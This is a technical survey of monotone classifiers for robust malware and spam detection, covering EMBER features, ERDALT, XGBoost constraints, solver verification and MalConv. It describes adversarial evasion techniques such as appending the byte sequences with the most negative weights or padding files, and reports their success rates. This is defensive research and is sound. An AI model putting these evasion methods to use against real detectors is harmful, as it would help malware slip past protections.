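Entropy, which measures how evenly the byte values are spread, behaves similarly. Encrypted data has an entropy close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, so high entropy can be a sign of hidden code. If an attacker appends 10,000 zeros to 10,000 bytes of encrypted data, the entropy falls from 8 bits per byte to about 5. Multiplying entropy by length gives a quantity that additions cannot lower. In this example, this product rises from 80,000 bits to nearly 100,000.

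Even a list of imports can stop being monotone when software turns it into numbers. EMBER hashes each imported function to one of 1,024 positions in the vector, so that the vector has a fixed length however many functions exist. Anderson and Roth used *FeatureHasher* from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. By default, *FeatureHasher* adds 1 to the position for some strings and subtracts 1 for others, which reduces the distortion when several strings share a position. Importing one more function can therefore lower a feature. In an example from the scikit-learn documentation, the word "bird" lowers its position from 0 to −1. Turning this setting off makes every import add 1, so the features stay monotone even when strings share a position.

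These problems remain in current feature sets. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updates the format to 2,568 numbers, keeping the byte histogram and adding more ratios, such as a section's size divided by the file's size. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes EMBER as a standard feature definition and attacks a classifier trained on the 2018 version. Android is easier in this respect. Herzog and colleagues chose it partly because every DREBIN feature is a string that an app either has or lacks, whereas such features are only part of the usual description of a Windows program.

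### Forty hand-picked features against EMBER

To measure how much the choice of features matters, Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 that an attacker without the source code would find hard to lower. These include the number of sections, the number of imported functions, a section's total entropy, and the number of certain keywords in imported function names. Others are signs of tampering, such as a missing signature or a change to the DOS stub, a small legacy program at the start of every Windows executable.

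They trained classifiers on 12,000 malicious files from 120 malware families and 12,000 harmless files. The test set had 4,611 harmless files and 55,000 malicious files from 550 families that were not in the training set.

To test robustness, they took 200 malicious files that the classifier detected and ran eight attacks on each, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks came from SecML Malware, a Python library whose attacks mostly pad a file, insert content or edit its header. They were black-box attacks, meaning that they used only the detector's output. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the share of the 200 files that no attack got past the detector. (The paper defines robustness as the share that was evaded, but its discussion of the results makes clear that the figures are the reverse.)

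| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Not evaded, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Not evaded, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

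Boosted trees are decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A nearest-neighbours classifier gives a file the label of the most similar training files.

On EMBER, the monotone boosted trees resisted the attacks for 73.5% of files, slightly fewer than the ordinary boosted trees. The constraint reduced the AUC by about 5 points and did not improve robustness, because the attacks could lower the feature values. On the 40 features, no attack evaded either monotone classifier, as the theory predicts if the features are monotone.

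But the ordinary classifiers did nearly as well on those features. No attack evaded the ordinary neural network, and attacks on only 3 of the 200 files evaded the random forest. Most of the measured robustness therefore came from the features, not the monotonicity constraint. Gimenez and colleagues considered the random forest the best compromise.

The constraint also lowered the AUC of boosted trees from 92.3% to 76.2%, probably because a higher feature value often doesn't make a program more suspicious. Large harmless programs import many functions, while packed malware may show very few. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a monotone one cannot treat a low number of imports as suspicious.

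The tests do not show that the ordinary classifiers are safe. With no evasions among 200 files, the true evasion rate under these attacks could be about 1.5%. More importantly, the attacks were run for only a short time and without knowledge of the model, so a white-box attacker might do much better against the ordinary classifiers.

### Learning safe combinations from attacks

Choosing features by hand requires an expert who knows what attackers can do, and it discards most of the available information. Gimenez and colleagues therefore developed ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation), which learns safe combinations of features from pairs of original and attacked files.

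For each pair, the method first subtracts the original file's feature vector from the attacked file's to get a perturbation vector. Suppose two features count a program's calls to CreateFile and to an equivalent function, CreateFileEx. If an attacker replaces one CreateFile call with a CreateFileEx call, a program's counts might change from (3, 1) to (2, 2), which gives a perturbation vector of (−1, +1). Because the first feature fell, a monotone classifier on the two counts might miss the modified file.

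ERDALT puts a linear layer between the features and the classifier, and each output of the layer is a weighted sum of the features. With weights a and b on the two counts, the swap changes the sum by b − a, so the sum never falls if b is at least as large as a. If the attacker can also swap in the other direction, the reverse swap changes the sum by a − b, so only equal weights are safe. The layer can then use the total number of calls to the two functions, which stays at 4 in the example.

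A monotone neural network takes the layer's outputs and computes the malware score. Training adjusts both parts together with three penalties:

1. The first penalises wrong classifications.
2. The second penalises the linear layer whenever it maps a perturbation vector to a negative value.
3. The third encourages the layer to keep features separate, so that it combines them only where this helps.

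The layer can also ignore a feature by giving it a weight of zero.

The proof that this is robust adds up the attacker's steps. Suppose the attacker turns program P into P′ through n transformations with perturbation vectors δ₁ to δₙ. Write x for the feature vector of P, x′ for that of P′, and L for the linear layer. The total change in the features is the sum of the individual changes:

x′ − x = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

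Since L is linear, with no constant term and no activation function, it can be applied to each step separately:

L(x′) − L(x) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ)

If L maps every perturbation vector to values that are zero or higher, no perturbation can lower any of the layer's outputs. The network above the layer is monotone, so the score cannot fall either. This holds for any number of transformations applied in any order.

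The proof assumes that there are finitely many perturbation vectors and that training includes all of them. This is plausible for counts, because replacing one call changes the counts by the same amount in every program. It is much less plausible for proportions, because the same attack produces a different perturbation vector for almost every file. In the earlier example, appending 10,000 bytes lowered the share of one byte value from 20% to 10%. In a program of 100,000 bytes with the same initial share, appending those bytes would lower the share only to about 18%.

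Combining the shares does not solve this either. A weighted sum of histogram shares is the average weight of the file's bytes, so an attacker can lower it by appending the byte value with the smallest weight. The only exceptions are sums with equal weights, which are the same for every file, and files that consist entirely of the lowest-weighted bytes. A combination that also includes file size could offset this decrease, but otherwise ERDALT can make histogram features safe only against the insertions in its examples.

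The proof also requires that no outputs be negative, but the training penalty only discourages negative outputs. A designer could check for them after training by applying the layer to every known perturbation vector, which would take very little computation. Passing this check would give a certificate against combinations of the known transformations, but not against new ones. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, not certified.

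### How the learned defences compare

Gimenez and colleagues compared ERDALT with two simpler ways of using attack examples, and gave each method 1,033 examples. Feature selection keeps only the features whose values did not fall in any example. Adversarial training adds the attacked files to the training data, labelled as malicious. All the results below are on EMBER features.

| Defence | Classifier | AUC | Not evaded |
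|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |

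ERDALT made the neural network more robust and slightly more accurate, but attacks still evaded it on 8 of the 200 files, either because the examples did not cover every perturbation or because the linear layer did not fully satisfy its constraint. The linear layer alone raised the share of files that resisted the attacks from 82% to 91%, and making the network above it monotone added another 5 points. Without the linear layer, making the network monotone reduced the share to 71.5%.

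ERDALT can use features that selection has to discard. In two of EMBER's eight feature groups, selection kept none or almost none of the features, while ERDALT used 85% and 94% of them. But in the tests, an ordinary random forest trained on the selected features had a higher AUC than ERDALT, and no attack evaded the forest.

Monotone boosted trees have a certificate provided that no attack lowers a selected feature, but the random forest on the same features has none, because raising a selected feature may still lower its score. The examples can only partly support the condition that no attack lowers a selected feature. For instance, none of the attacks that SecML Malware lists is designed to remove imports, so import features could pass the selection even though a malware developer can lower them. Requiring monotonicity also reduced AUC by 7 points compared with ordinary boosted trees on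 the same features.

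## Monotone linear models and decision trees

Once the designer has features that an attacker can only increase, they must train a model whose score never falls when those features increase. Forbidding negative weights is enough for a linear model. Decision trees need more complicated rules, but they can represent combinations of features that a linear model cannot.

### Logistic regression without negative weights

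Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. For a file with yes-or-no features x₁ to xₙ, the score is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. The probability that the file is malicious is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 50% when s = 0, so the classifier flags files with s ≥ 0.

Fleshman and colleagues add the condition that no weight may be negative. A file with no features scores b, and each feature present either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. The bias has to be negative, since otherwise the classifier would flag every file. The larger its magnitude, the more suspicious evidence a detection requires. If b = −2, for example, the weights of the features present must add up to at least 2 for the file to be flagged.

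Each small training step changes the weight of every feature present in a training file in proportion to the file's label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) minus the predicted probability that it is malicious. If the model gives a harmless file a probability of 0.4, the weights of its features fall by 0.4 times the step size. A malicious file with the same probability raises the weights of its features by 0.6 times the step size. The weights of features found mostly in harmless files therefore tend to fall. After each step, the training program sets any negative weight to zero, but the bias can stay negative.

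Fleshman and colleagues write that harmless-looking features still help to set the bias, but this can only be true during training. In the finished model, a feature with zero weight contributes nothing to any score, so deleting all such features and retraining to the optimum would give an equally good model. Harmless files do affect the bias, because the more suspicious features they contain, the more evidence must be needed to flag a file.

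Setting the negative weights to zero can also cause false positives, because benign features no longer lower a harmless file's score. A legitimate app might have all five features of the invented Android example from the beginning. The unconstrained classifier accepts this app, but the constrained one gives it a score of 3.2 and flags it.

### Experiments on byte sequences and spam

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on malware and email. For malware, each feature recorded whether a file contained one of the million most frequent six-byte sequences in 2 million training files. The unconstrained model used lasso regularisation, a penalty that sets most weights to zero, which left about 67,000 sequences in use. The monotone model didn't need this penalty because clipping already removed many features.

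The white-box attacker added the sequences with the most negative weights to an unused section at the end of each malicious file. Adding 41 of them, or at most 246 bytes, got every file past the unconstrained model. The monotone model has no negative weights, so this attack never succeeds against it.

The spam experiment used two public collections from the TREC conference, with 37,822 messages from 2006 and 75,419 from 2007. About two thirds of each were spam. The features recorded which of the 10,000 most common words a message contained. The attacker could identify which words would help by inspecting the model, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammers had to guess or test them.

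| | Malware | Spam 2006 | Spam 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions needed to evade the unconstrained model every time | 41 sequences | 7 words | 4 words |
| Accuracy, unconstrained | 95.5% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy, monotone | 91.1% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Detection rate, unconstrained | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Detection rate, monotone | 88.5% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Precision, unconstrained | 92.6% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
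| Precision, monotone | 91.5% | 91.2% | 96.2% |

The monotone constraint does more harm than the drop in accuracy suggests. On malware, accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, but the share of malicious files that the model missed rose from 1.3% to 11.5%. The result was worse on the 2006 spam collection. If the test messages had the same mix as the whole collection, the monotone filter blocked roughly 15% of legitimate mail, which few users would tolerate. A spam filter probably relies heavily on words typical of legitimate mail, and the monotone filter cannot use them. Still, the monotone filter compares better under attack. Fleshman and colleagues cite an earlier defence that detected 74% of spam in the 2006 collection, with a precision of 77%, against a weaker version of the attack.

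They also suggest running both models and using the unconstrained one's output until a detector signals an attack. That would recover the lost accuracy, but the guarantee would hold only if the detector never missed an attack.

The malware guarantee also depends on where the attacker adds bytes. Appending leaves every existing six-byte sequence intact. Inserting bytes in the middle of a file can break up to five sequences that span the insertion point, and adding a section means editing the header, which can change sequences there. If a sequence lost this way has a positive weight and occurs nowhere else in the file, the score falls. Fleshman and colleagues expect their approach to survive insertions between functions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for this model.

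### What trees add

A linear model cannot represent some simple monotone rules. Suppose a detector should flag programs that record keystrokes and open network connections, and programs that encrypt documents and delete backups, but no other pairs of these four features. For a linear model to flag both pairs, the weights in each pair must add up to at least the detection threshold. All four weights then add up to at least twice the threshold, so either "records keystrokes and encrypts documents" or "opens connections and deletes backups" must also reach it. The model therefore flags at least one pair that it shouldn't.

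A decision tree can represent this rule exactly. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds a number. With boosted trees, a file reaches one leaf in each tree, and its score is the sum of the numbers in those leaves.

Incer and colleagues trained their malware classifier with XGBoost, a widely used boosting library that supports monotone constraints. The designer gives each feature a 1 if the score must not fall as the feature rises, a −1 if the score must not rise, and a 0 if there is no constraint (XGBoost, *Monotonic Constraints*). Giving a feature such as "signed by Microsoft" a −1 has the same effect as reversing the feature and giving it a 1.

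### How XGBoost keeps a tree monotone

XGBoost builds a tree from the top by choosing the split (a question about one feature) that most reduces the error, and then splitting the resulting groups in the same way. The source file XGBoost's *split_evaluator.h* (version 3.0.4) shows how the constraints enter:

1. For each possible split, the program calculates the best value for the files on each side. If a value lies outside the bounds that apply to that part of the tree, it moves the value to the nearest bound.
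2. If the feature has an increasing constraint and the side with the higher feature values gets the lower score, the program sets the benefit of the split to minus infinity, so it never chooses that split.
3. After a split on such a feature, the midpoint between the two values becomes an upper bound for everything below the low side and a lower bound for everything below the high side. Both sides also keep any tighter bounds from further up.

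The following example uses invented numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, each leaf's value is the share of its training files that are malicious. XGBoost would calculate the same value for a first tree with squared error, a starting prediction of zero and no regularisation. All features have increasing constraints.

The training data has 220 programs, and the first split is on whether a program records keystrokes. Of the 120 that don't, 24 are malicious, so the "no" side has a value of 0.2. Of the 100 that do, 80 are malicious, so the "yes" side has a value of 0.8. The "yes" value is higher, as monotonicity requires. The midpoint of the two values is 0.5, so no later leaf on the "no" side may exceed 0.5 and no later leaf on the "yes" side may be below it.

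On the "no" side, the program splits on whether a file imports encryption functions. The values would be 0.1 for files without them and 0.7 for files with them, but the upper bound reduces the 0.7 to 0.5.

On the "yes" side, splitting on the same question would reduce the total squared error by 6.0, because all 60 programs without encryption functions are malicious, compared with 20 of the 40 that have them. The harmless ones may be remote-support tools that encrypt their connections. But an attacker could then lower a program's score from 1.0 to 0.5 by adding an encryption import, so XGBoost rejects the split. It splits instead on whether the program injects code into other processes, which reduces the error by only 3.8. The values would be 0.4 without injection and 0.9 with it, but the lower bound raises the first to 0.5.

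| Records keystrokes | Second question | Malicious files | Share | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no encryption functions | 10 of 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| no | encryption functions | 14 of 20 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| yes | no injection | 8 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| yes | injection | 72 of 80 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Checking the direction of each split would not have been enough. Every split in this tree has the correct order, but with the original shares as leaf values, a program with only encryption functions would score 0.7, and adding a keystroke import would lower its score to 0.4. At a threshold of 0.6, the program would then evade detection. With the bounds, it scores 0.5 with or without the import, so the attack no longer lowers the score, but at that threshold the tree now misses the program even if the attacker adds nothing.

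The bounds always keep the tree monotone. Two files that differ only in one constrained feature follow the same path until the tree splits on that feature at a value between theirs. If there is no such split, they reach the same leaf. If there is one, the file with the lower value reaches a leaf whose score is at or below the midpoint, and the other file reaches one whose score is at or above it. Later splits cannot undo this because they can only tighten the bounds.

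If no tree's output falls when a feature rises, the sum of their outputs cannot fall. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which uses monotone boosted trees to predict how well chemicals dissolve, states this as a lemma for any sum of monotone models with non-negative weights. The guarantee therefore covers the whole classifier, however many trees it has.

### What the greedy method gives up

XGBoost is greedy, picking the best split available at each point without looking ahead, and its rules exclude some monotone classifiers that would fit the data better. One reason is that it fixes the bound at the midpoint before choosing the later splits. In the example, the bound is 0.5, but the two middle leaves contain 40 files, 22 of them malicious, so a common value of 0.55 would fit them better.

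Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, give an example in which the loss is larger. The first split, on the constrained feature, produces values of 0.3 and 0.6, so the midpoint rule caps the left side at 0.45. The right side then splits on a second, unconstrained feature into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8. One group on the left has a true value of 0.7. Raising the constrained feature would move its members to the 0.8 leaf, not the 0.5 leaf, so the group's value only has to stay below 0.8. The midpoint rule still gives it 0.45.

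LightGBM, another boosting library, now offers both of the alternatives that Auguste and colleagues proposed:

- **Basic**, the default, uses the midpoint, so the group gets 0.45.
- **Intermediate** uses the actual leaf values on the other side as bounds and updates them as the tree grows. The lowest value on the right is 0.5, so the group gets 0.5.
- **Advanced** keeps separate bounds for different ranges of the other features. It compares the group only with the 0.8 leaf, so the group gets its true value of 0.7.

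The practical gains seem small. Auguste and colleagues predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with constraints on age, education and working hours. Their best method reduced the prediction loss by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% at the point where the loss was lowest. They expected larger gains from larger trees.

That method also included a penalty on constrained splits near the top of a tree, because they restrict almost every leaf below them. In LightGBM, a penalty of 2 rules out these splits on the first two levels. By the formula of Auguste and colleagues, it also halves their estimated benefit on the third. The penalty is unlikely to help a malware detector in which every feature has a constraint, because there are no unconstrained splits to prefer.

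According to *DISSOLVR*, CatBoost, a third library, first fixes the structure of a tree and then adjusts the leaf values to respect the constraints. In the worked example, a least-squares adjustment would set both middle leaves to 0.55. However, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a credit-risk benchmark, describes CatBoost as restricting splits during construction, like the other two libraries.

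According to XGBoost's documentation, monotone constraints can make trees unnecessarily shallow when training uses one of the faster methods, which consider only a limited number of thresholds per feature. If the constraints rule out all of them, the tree stops growing. The suggested remedy is to consider more thresholds, but this doesn't help with yes-or-no features, which have only one possible split. Version 3.4.0 added a rule for trees that predict several outputs at once, which doesn't help a detector with a single malware score. Under this rule, if a split violates the constraint for one output, both sides get the same value for that output, so the split can still improve the others.

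LightGBM loses the guarantee if it is set to put a small linear model in each leaf instead of a number, because it does not enforce the constraints on those models. It also cannot constrain categorical features, whose values are labels without an order, so a designer has to encode each label as a separate yes-or-no feature.

### Searching for violations with a solver

Requiring every tree to be monotone is stricter than necessary. If adding a feature lowers one tree's output by 0.2 but always raises another's by at least 0.5, the sum still rises. Chen and colleagues therefore check the whole classifier. They let training produce a model that may violate monotonicity, then use a solver to find a violation, repair it and search again.

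The classifier is a list of rules such as "if the site doesn't use WebAssembly and has at most one background thread, add −1.99". Its score is the sum of the numbers from the rules that apply. Any set of decision trees can be written this way, with one rule per leaf, but the rules don't have to form a tree.

The verifier turns the search for a violation into an integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns record which conditions are true for two imaginary inputs, x and x′. The constraints require x′ to have a higher value of the monotone feature, the same values of all other features, and a lower score. Any solution is a counterexample, and the classifier is proved monotone if the solver shows that none exists.

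After finding a counterexample, the trainer adds a constraint that the rules applying to x must not add up to more than those applying to x′. It then trains for one more pass over the data under all the constraints so far, and the solver checks the new model. Once no violations remain, the program adds another tree from XGBoost and starts again. The procedure always ends, but it can fail if the constraints contradict each other.

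Chen and colleagues tested it on 4,000 websites, half of which secretly mined cryptocurrency, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 links posted on Twitter. The three datasets have 7, 15 and 25 features, respectively. The table gives the detection rate, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Model | Mining websites | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 100% (0.3%) | 87.0% (2.3%) | 99.0% (1.5%) |
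| XGBoost, monotone | 99.8% (0.3%) | 86.7% (2.7%) | 99.4% (1.7%) |
| Solver-verified rules, monotone | 100% (0.3%) | 83.2% (3.2%) | 96.3% (3.5%) |
| Linear, non-negative weights | 97.7% (0.2%) | 70.1% (2.4%) | 93.2% (18.6%) |

For monotonicity alone, the solver was not worth using. XGBoost's built-in constraints performed better on both larger datasets, even though the rules can represent everything that trees can. The solver-verified models presumably did worse because of the repairs during training. They took a median of 29 hours to train for accounts and three days for links, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost.

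The table also shows how much trees can improve on a linear model, although the comparison somewhat favours the trees. Chen and colleagues constrained only 6 of the 15 account features and 7 of the 25 link features in XGBoost, but required all the linear model's weights to be non-negative. This also helps to explain why monotonicity reduced XGBoost's performance so little here.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks against an attack that searched for violations of monotonicity near the training examples, without proving that the networks were monotone. The same kind of search still found violations in the trained networks on all three datasets.

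The solver's real advantage is that it can enforce other properties. Chen and colleagues define four:

- **Stability:** changing one feature to any value moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
- **High confidence:** if the classifier gives an input a malicious probability of at least 98%, changing a feature that is cheap to alter cannot reverse the decision.
- **Redundancy:** to reverse such a decision, the attacker has to change features in several separate groups.
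- **Small neighbourhood:** small changes to the features cause only small changes in the score.

The high-confidence property helps with features that an attacker can easily raise or lower, such as the number of hashtags in a spammer's tweets. Incer and colleagues had to drop such features. A tree model without the four features that are easiest to manipulate detected 79.9% of the spam links. The solver-verified model used them and detected 97.6%, though with a false positive rate of 5.4%. Its guarantee is narrower than monotonicity, since it covers only confident detections and an attacker who manipulates only one such feature.

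A classifier can also satisfy several properties at once. One that satisfied monotonicity and all four others detected 81.6% of spam accounts at a false positive rate of 2.4%, while unconstrained XGBoost detected 87.0% at 2.3%. However, the constrained classifier used only six rounds of boosting on 15 features. Incer and colleagues' malware classifier had about 100,000 features to choose from, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the solver could handle a model of that size.

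## Monotone neural networks for raw bytes and behaviour logs

Linear models and trees work on predefined features, while neural networks can also learn from a file's raw bytes or a log of what a program did. Restricting a neural network's weights can make it monotone, but the guarantee covers only the network's numerical inputs. With raw bytes, adding content to a file does not always raise those inputs.

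### Why every layer needs the constraint

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by learned weights, adds the products and a bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged.

A network is monotone if it has no negative weights and its activation functions never fall as their input rises. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves this layer by layer for a network with one input, and the same proof works for any number of inputs. Suppose two files have inputs x ≤ x′. With non-negative weights, every sum in the first layer is at least as large for x′ as for x, and the activation function preserves that order. The inputs to the second layer are therefore also at least as large for x′,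 and the argument repeats up to the final score. The biases can have either sign because they are the same for both files.

Such a network can represent the rule that defeated the linear model in the previous section, which flags programs that record keystrokes and open connections, or that encrypt documents and delete backups. It needs two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(records keystrokes + opens connections − 1)

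h₂ = ReLU(encrypts documents + deletes backups − 1)

Each unit outputs 1 only if both of its features are present, and the detector flags a file if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. With yes-or-no features, a single hidden layer of this kind can represent any monotone rule, using one unit for each minimal combination of features that should trigger a detection. But the number of such combinations can be enormous.

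In an ordinary network, constraining only the last layer to non-negative weights makes the score monotone in the hidden units, but not necessarily in the features of the file. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(records keystrokes − has a settings screen) and the output layer gives it a weight of +1. If a program records keystrokes, adding a settings screen lowers the unit from 1 to 0, which lowers the score. This contradicts Fleshman and colleagues' statement that it is enough for the last layer to have non-negative weights and non-negative inputs, although they constrained every layer in their own models.

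Herzog and colleagues compared constraining only the last layer of an Android malware network with constraining every layer. With only the last layer constrained, the white-box attack still evaded detection for every sample, and the F1 score without an attack fell from 37.5% to 17.5%. With every layer constrained, no attack succeeded, and the F1 score fell by another 4.4 points, to 13.1%.

### Min-max networks

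Sill's *Monotonic Networks* (1997) introduced a different design, which uses maximum and minimum operations in place of activation functions. It sorts a set of linear functions into groups, takes the largest value within each group, and then takes the smallest of the group results:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (w⁽ᵏʲ⁾ · x − t⁽ᵏʲ⁾)

Here k indexes the groups, j indexes the linear functions within a group, w⁽ᵏʲ⁾ is the weight vector of one function and t⁽ᵏʲ⁾ is its offset. Sill keeps each weight positive by writing it as eᶻ and training z without constraints. Every linear function then increases with each of its inputs, and the maximum or minimum of increasing functions is also increasing.

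For example, a detector might count how many documents a program encrypts (x) and how many backups it deletes (y), and flag the program if both counts are at least 5. Two groups with one function each are enough, because min(x − 5, y − 5) is zero or more exactly when both counts reach 5. (Weights of the form eᶻ cannot be exactly zero, but they can be small enough not to matter here.)

Sill proved that min-max networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes as closely as desired. The proof uses a grid over the input space, with a separate group for each grid point. Since the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size is enough.

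Training is also difficult. Each training example adjusts only the one linear function that determines its output. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) reports that training often gets stuck for this reason, and replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth versions in which every function has some influence. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the basic design. It takes maxima over linear functions, passes each one through a small monotone network, and outputs the minimum.

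### What non-negative ReLU networks cannot express

A ReLU network without negative weights can only compute convex functions. The value of a convex function midway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Such a network therefore can't compute the detector in the last example. A program that encrypts 10 documents and deletes no backups and one that encrypts none and deletes 10 backups should both score below the threshold. A program that encrypts 5 and deletes 5 is midway between them, so its score can't exceed their average, and the network misses it however many units it has.

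The limit matters for counts and continuous measurements. With yes-or-no features, it doesn't restrict which files a detector can flag, because no file lies midway between two others.

Designers used to avoid the problem with activation functions such as the sigmoid, which levels off at both ends. These slow training, because changing a weight has almost no effect on the output where the function is nearly flat. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, kept ReLU but gave some units in each layer its mirror image, −ReLU(−z), which leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns positive ones into zero. In the example, the detector can add the mirrored ReLU of x − 5 to that of y − 5. The sum is zero if both counts are at least 5 and negative otherwise.

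Runje and Shankaranarayana gave a third group of units a bounded activation function built from the other two. They proved that the resulting networks can approximate any continuous monotone function, but the networks in their proof may need as many layers as there are inputs. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) showed that four layers are enough and that the bounded function is unnecessary if the layers alternate between ReLU and its mirror image.

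They also found that forbidding positive weights works better than forbidding negative ones. Two layers of non-positive weights reverse the order twice, so the network is still monotone. The ReLU between them behaves like a mirrored ReLU, which gives the required alternation without a special activation function.

The final design of Sartor and colleagues removes the constraint on weights altogether. It splits each layer's weights W into the positive ones, W⁺, and the negative ones, W⁻, and computes

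W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

where σ is the activation function. When x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and the negative weight turns that fall into a rise. Training can therefore choose any weights and the layer stays monotone.

On five public datasets, this design did at least as well as every earlier monotone network in the comparison. It classified 94% of heart disease cases correctly, against 75% for a min-max network and 89% for a non-negative network with sigmoids. On loan defaults the three were almost equal, at 65.4%, 64.9% and 65.2%. But the networks had to be monotone in only a few features, such as 2 of 13 for heart disease, so these results are weak evidence of how well the design would work for a malware detector that has to be monotone in all of them.

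### Hard constraints and soft penalties

A designer could also discourage negative weights during training instead of forbidding them, in the hope of losing less accuracy. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, compared the two approaches on the DREBIN apps. The paper used the type of network that Grosse and colleagues had attacked and the same attack, which adds features to an app's manifest.

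| Network | Evasion rate | Malware missed without an attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 96.7% | 6.3% | 0.21% |
| Soft penalty on negative weights | 18.9% | 11.2% | 1.71% |
| No negative weights allowed | 0% | 6.3% | 0.75% |

The soft penalty was worse on every measure. This may be because a small negative weight adds little to the penalty, but a later layer can multiply its effect by a large positive weight. To correct for this, Kouzemtchenko also penalised negative values inside the network, but this did not help significantly.

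With the hard constraint, the share of missed malware stayed the same, but the false positive rate rose by a factor of about 3.5, from 2,100 to 7,500 false alarms per million harmless apps. Kouzemtchenko nevertheless describes this as no significant loss of accuracy. The comparison is slightly uneven because the constrained network trained for 30 passes over the data and the unconstrained one for 10.

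Kouzemtchenko also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another network. It appeared to reduce the evasion rate to between 3% and 7%. But when the attack used the unprotected network to choose its additions, 95.3% of the modified apps also got past a distilled network. Distillation had only hidden the information the attack uses to choose features, while the hard constraint works without hiding anything.

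### How MalConv reads a file

MalConv, the raw-byte network that Huang and colleagues smoothed, has no list of features that an attacker could add to. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, designed it to process programs of about two million bytes in four steps:

1. **Embedding.** A table converts each byte into eight learned numbers. The byte's own value would be misleading, because byte 200 is not "more" of anything than byte 100.
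2. **Gated convolution.** The network divides the file into consecutive windows of 500 bytes. In each window, 128 filters look for learned patterns. Each filter computes two weighted sums, and the second one controls how much of the first gets through.
3. **Max pooling.** For each filter, the network keeps only the largest output from any window.
4. **Output.** A final stage turns the 128 maxima into a malware score.

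Raff and colleagues chose max pooling because a telling pattern may occur only once in a large file, and an average over thousands of windows would wash it out. Max pooling also makes part of the network monotone. If hⱼ(i) is the output of filter j in window i, the pooled value is

rⱼ = maxᵢ hⱼ(i)

Appending complete new windows adds candidates to this maximum without removing any, so rⱼ cannot fall. If the output stage has no negative weights, the score cannot fall either. Unlike in an ordinary network, constraining the part after the pooling is enough, so the embedding and filters can have weights of any sign. Fleshman and colleagues nevertheless constrained every layer and did not test whether a less constrained version would have been more accurate.

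This argument covers only additions that leave the existing windows unchanged. Inserting a single byte near the start of a file shifts everything after it, so almost every window contains a different stretch of bytes and any filter's output may fall. If the file is already at the size limit, the insertion also cuts bytes off the end of the input. Adding a section changes the header, and therefore at least one existing window. The argument also assumes that the positions filled by appended bytes were previously empty, which is not true of MalConv.

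### The attack on 1,000 files

Fleshman and colleagues attacked both versions of MalConv with 1,000 randomly chosen malicious files. They appended an unused section to each file and calculated how to change the embedding of that section's bytes to make the file look harmless. Because a changed vector rarely corresponds to an actual byte, they replaced each one with the vector of the nearest real byte.

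The attack evaded the unconstrained network with 95.4% of the files, but the non-negative network with only 0.6%. The other 4.6% failed against the unconstrained network because their scores were so close to 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 1, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could get around this by removing the last step of the score calculation.

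| Without an attack | Unconstrained MalConv | Non-negative MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Detection rate | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Precision | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 98.1% | 95.3% |

As with the byte-sequence model, most of the cost is in missed malware, which rose from 2.8% to 11.2% of malicious files.

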